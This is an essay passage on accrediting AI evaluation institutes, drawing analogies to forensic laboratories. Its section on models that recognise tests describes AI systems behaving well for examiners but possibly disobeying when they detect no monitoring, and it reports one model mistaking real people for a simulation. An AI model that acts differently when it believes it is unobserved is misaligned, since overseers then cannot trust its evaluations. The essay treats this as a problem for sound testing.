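A few organisations have obtained accreditation for some kind of AI testing or inspection. In South Korea, a laboratory at Dong-Eui University added ISO/IEC TS 4213, a standard for evaluating machine learning performance, to its scope of accreditation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector*.

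In June 2026 ANAB accredited an inspection laboratory owned by the chipmaker NVIDIA (ANSI, *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab*, 2026). The laboratory inspects the safety of robots and other physical AI systems under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. Other companies build these systems with NVIDIA's Halos technology, so NVIDIA has a commercial interest in their success. Accreditation evidently does not require the separation from industry that many people would expect of an independent AI evaluator.

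Singapore has designed a scheme to accredit firms that test generative AI applications. It is expected to start in the third quarter of 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. Accreditation would cover a documented scope and last 12 months, which suits a fast-moving field better than UKAS's four-year cycle. The foundation says accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. But it also offers to introduce accredited firms to possible customers, so it would be promoting the firms it judges.

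None of these three scopes covers tests for dangerous abilities in the most advanced models. China also has a national standard for evaluating large models, the Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型* (2025), which sets out measures of how well models understand and generate material. An accreditation body could base a narrow scope on such a standard, but that scope would leave out most of what AI institutes were set up to test.

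### Evidence that ages and belongs to someone else

A validated blood alcohol test can remain useful for a long time because alcohol does not change, but an AI test may become useless within months. Once several models score close to 100 per cent, the test can no longer distinguish between them. Its questions may also leak into training data, which is more likely when the test reuses old material, as 38 per cent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review did. Prompts that brought out the full ability of last year's models may not do the same for this year's.

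Crime laboratories can often keep part of a sample for retesting. An AI institute may lose access to a closed model when its test ends, and the developer may later change the version that customers use. An access agreement could require the developer to preserve the tested version for a few years. The developer could also record a cryptographic hash of the model's files, a short code that changes if the files change. If the institute could compute the hash itself, it could check whether a model it received later was the one it had tested.

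To gain time, AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier model that closely resembles the one the developer will release. It acknowledged that nobody has settled how to define or verify that resemblance. A crime laboratory would have the same problem if it tested one packet of powder and reported on another.

AI institutes also have few peers to be compared with. The main American forensic accreditor could compare 359 laboratories in 2009, while the international network of AI institutes has ten members. Ten is too few for some of the usual scoring methods, and members may not want to share their secret tests with foreign governments.

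### Models that recognise a test

Forensic examiners in Houston sometimes recognise a test, but in an AI evaluation the system being tested may itself recognise the test and behave differently as a result. NAAIMES treats this as a threat to validity, because the clues that reveal a test are unlikely to be present in ordinary use.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake in AISI's tests and took real people for part of a simulation. A model's belief about whether it is being tested could therefore make it look safer than it is, if it behaves well for examiners, or more dangerous than it is, if it becomes reckless when it thinks nothing is real.

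NAAIMES advises evaluators to report when a model says it is being tested, but warns that a model may notice without saying so. Researchers do not yet have a settled way to measure such unspoken awareness. Removing the runs in which a model mentioned a test would not solve the problem, because the model might also have noticed in some of the remaining runs. Houston's statistics have a milder version of this weakness, since an examiner may suspect a case is fake and not report it.

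An institute can at least measure the effect of obvious clues that a task is a test by running the task in two versions, one artificial and one realistic. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2 of 200 artificial runs (1 per cent) and 14 of 200 realistic runs (7 per cent). The difference is 6 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If there were no difference, the institute would learn less, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

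Greater realism can also increase the risk of harm, as AISI learned when it gave agents open access to the internet. How realistic a test needs to be depends on its purpose. Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested may not matter if it is answering a chemistry question as well as it can, but it matters a great deal when evaluators want to find out whether the model would disobey instructions if it detected no monitoring.

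### Would accreditation freeze immature methods?

Critics fear that accreditation would lock in today's methods before the science is ready. This would be a serious problem if an institute's scope of accreditation listed every approved method in detail. Staff who found a better way to elicit a model's hacking ability would have to keep using the old one or report unaccredited results until assessors approved the change, and neither option would encourage improvement.

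International standards can take even longer to change. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of AI system testing, took more than five years to establish, according to ETRI, the Korean research institute that led the work. A developer that released a major model every two months would release 30 in five years. Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which TechNode Global describes as the first international standard for testing generative AI.

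Accreditation bodies can reduce the delay by granting a flexible scope. They assess a laboratory's procedure for developing and validating methods, then let it make changes within agreed limits. A drug laboratory could add a newly invented drug to its tests without waiting for an assessor, as long as it validated the change and kept an up-to-date list of its methods. At the next visit, assessors would examine some of the changes and could restrict the scope if the evidence was poor.

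AISI's preregistration is partly similar, since it sets rules for tuning prompts but leaves the final prompts open. Assessors could check that staff had followed those rules without approving each prompt. They could do something similar with the TEVV-Athlon Framework, which NIST published as a draft in August 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for designing customised AI evaluations.

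A flexible scope works only if assessors can tell good validation from bad. A drug laboratory can add a known amount of a new drug to clean blood and check whether its method measures that amount correctly. Question-and-answer tests can come fairly close to this, because experts can check the answers and people can take the same test for comparison. An institute could check its elicitation methods on models with planted abilities, though such models have limits.

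No comparable check exists for tests of whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. The critics are therefore right about these tests, and an accreditation body should exclude them from its scope until researchers have better ways to validate them. The critics' objection is much weaker for secure record-keeping and simple automated tests.

Even with a flexible scope, an institute might neglect its hardest work. If ministers and developers preferred accredited results, staff would have a reason to concentrate on tests that were easy to validate. NAAIMES warns that automation can have a similar effect by favouring abilities that a machine can easily score. An institute could reserve some testing time for new, unaccredited methods and label the results clearly. The institute should still report an alarming result from such a method to ministers and the developer at once, because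 the accredited tests may have missed the danger.
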